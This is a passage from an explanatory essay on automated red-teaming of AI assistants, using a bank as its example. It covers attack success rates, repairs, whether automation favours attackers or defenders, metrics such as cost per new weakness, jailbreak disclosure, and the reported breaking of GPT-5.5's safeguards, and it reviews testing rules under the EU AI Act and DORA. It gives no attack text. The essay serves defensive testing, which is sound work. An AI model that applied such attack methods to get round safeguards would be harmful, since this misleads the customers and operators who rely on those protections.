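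A result from Mao and colleagues supports the lesson of PIPETTE. When they removed the component that checks the collection for gaps and poor hypotheses, success during the search fell only from 74.0 to 72.5 per cent, but success on new tasks fell by 17.8 points. A team that tracked only its tool's success rate during the search would have thought the component useless.

The explanations also help with repairs. On one set of tasks, blocking the conditions that made the attacks possible cut their success rate by 41 percentage points, 14 more than the best general defence did. If the rate started at the main experiment's average of 76 per cent, about 35 per cent of attacks still succeeded after the repairs.

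### Whether automation favours attackers or defenders

Thieves can use the same tools as the bank, and they need only one weakness that the bank has missed. But the bank can search first. It can attack a new version before customers see it, with full access to its logs and permissions, and a single repair then protects everyone. If a thief later uses the same tool, the bank will already have fixed most of the weaknesses the tool can detect.

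Suppose a new version has 20 weaknesses. The bank finds and fixes each with a probability of 90 per cent, and a thief finds each of the remaining ones with a probability of 50 per cent. On average, the thief finds

20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.

If better tools raise the bank's rate to 95 per cent and the thief's to 90 per cent, the average is 0.9, so the two improvements nearly cancel out. If only the thief gets better tools, the average rises to 1.8. Automation therefore leaves a defender who stops testing worse off. It also helps attackers where defenders can't make repairs, as with copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

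FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The wide gap between the models FAR.AI tested is some reason for optimism, since it says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence. At present, automation seems to most benefit developers who use it early and can fix the weaknesses it finds. The bank can't retrain a hosted model, so its most dependable fix is often to restrict what the assistant can do.

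### Measures that show progress

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of progress, and PISmith's 7,132 successful attacks are an example. The success rate on a fixed list is also a poor measure, because developers can repair only the faults on the list. Hours spent and prompts sent measure effort, and can rise without anyone learning anything new.

The cost per new weakness is more informative. If the bank spends £10,000 on a round that finds 20 different weaknesses, each costs £500. If a later round with the same budget finds four, each costs £2,500, which suggests that the easy ones are gone. But the cost also rises when testers run out of ideas, so the bank should change the testers or tools from time to time. The bank also has to count strategies rather than wordings. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, it took about 10 attempts to find each weakness but about 150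 to find each family.

Two independent teams can help the bank estimate what remains. If one finds *n*₁ weaknesses, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the total is roughly

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 probably have not been found. If both teams use the same tool, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

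The bank should also record how long each repair takes, from the first report to a successful retest. If it stops counting when developers release a fix, it can miss that the fix failed. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Delays can also begin before the first report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A bank that publishes a contact address and promises not to sue honest testers will hear about more weaknesses sooner.

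Recurrence is the share of repaired weaknesses that return after a later change. If 3 of 30 previously blocked attacks work again after a model update, recurrence is 10 per cent, and the bank should delay the update. A rate of zero is necessary, but it is weak evidence of security because it covers only attacks the bank already knows about.

### What rules and commitments require

Companies' commitments to repeated testing are mostly voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies on how they evaluate their models for severe risks and what safeguards they use, and four more joined later. By 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies concern dangers such as weapons, so they don't require companies to test whether a payment description can mislead a bank's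 customer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but sets no fixed interval. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms selected by their regulators to undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. The model behind a bank's AI assistant could be replaced several times in that period, so a bank that tested only when required would usually be relying on a report about a system it no longer ran.

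A regulator that demanded more frequent tests would still have trouble comparing the results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. Until there is one, the bank's contract with its AI company could also give the bank permission to attack the assistant, and could set a deadline for repairing serious faults.
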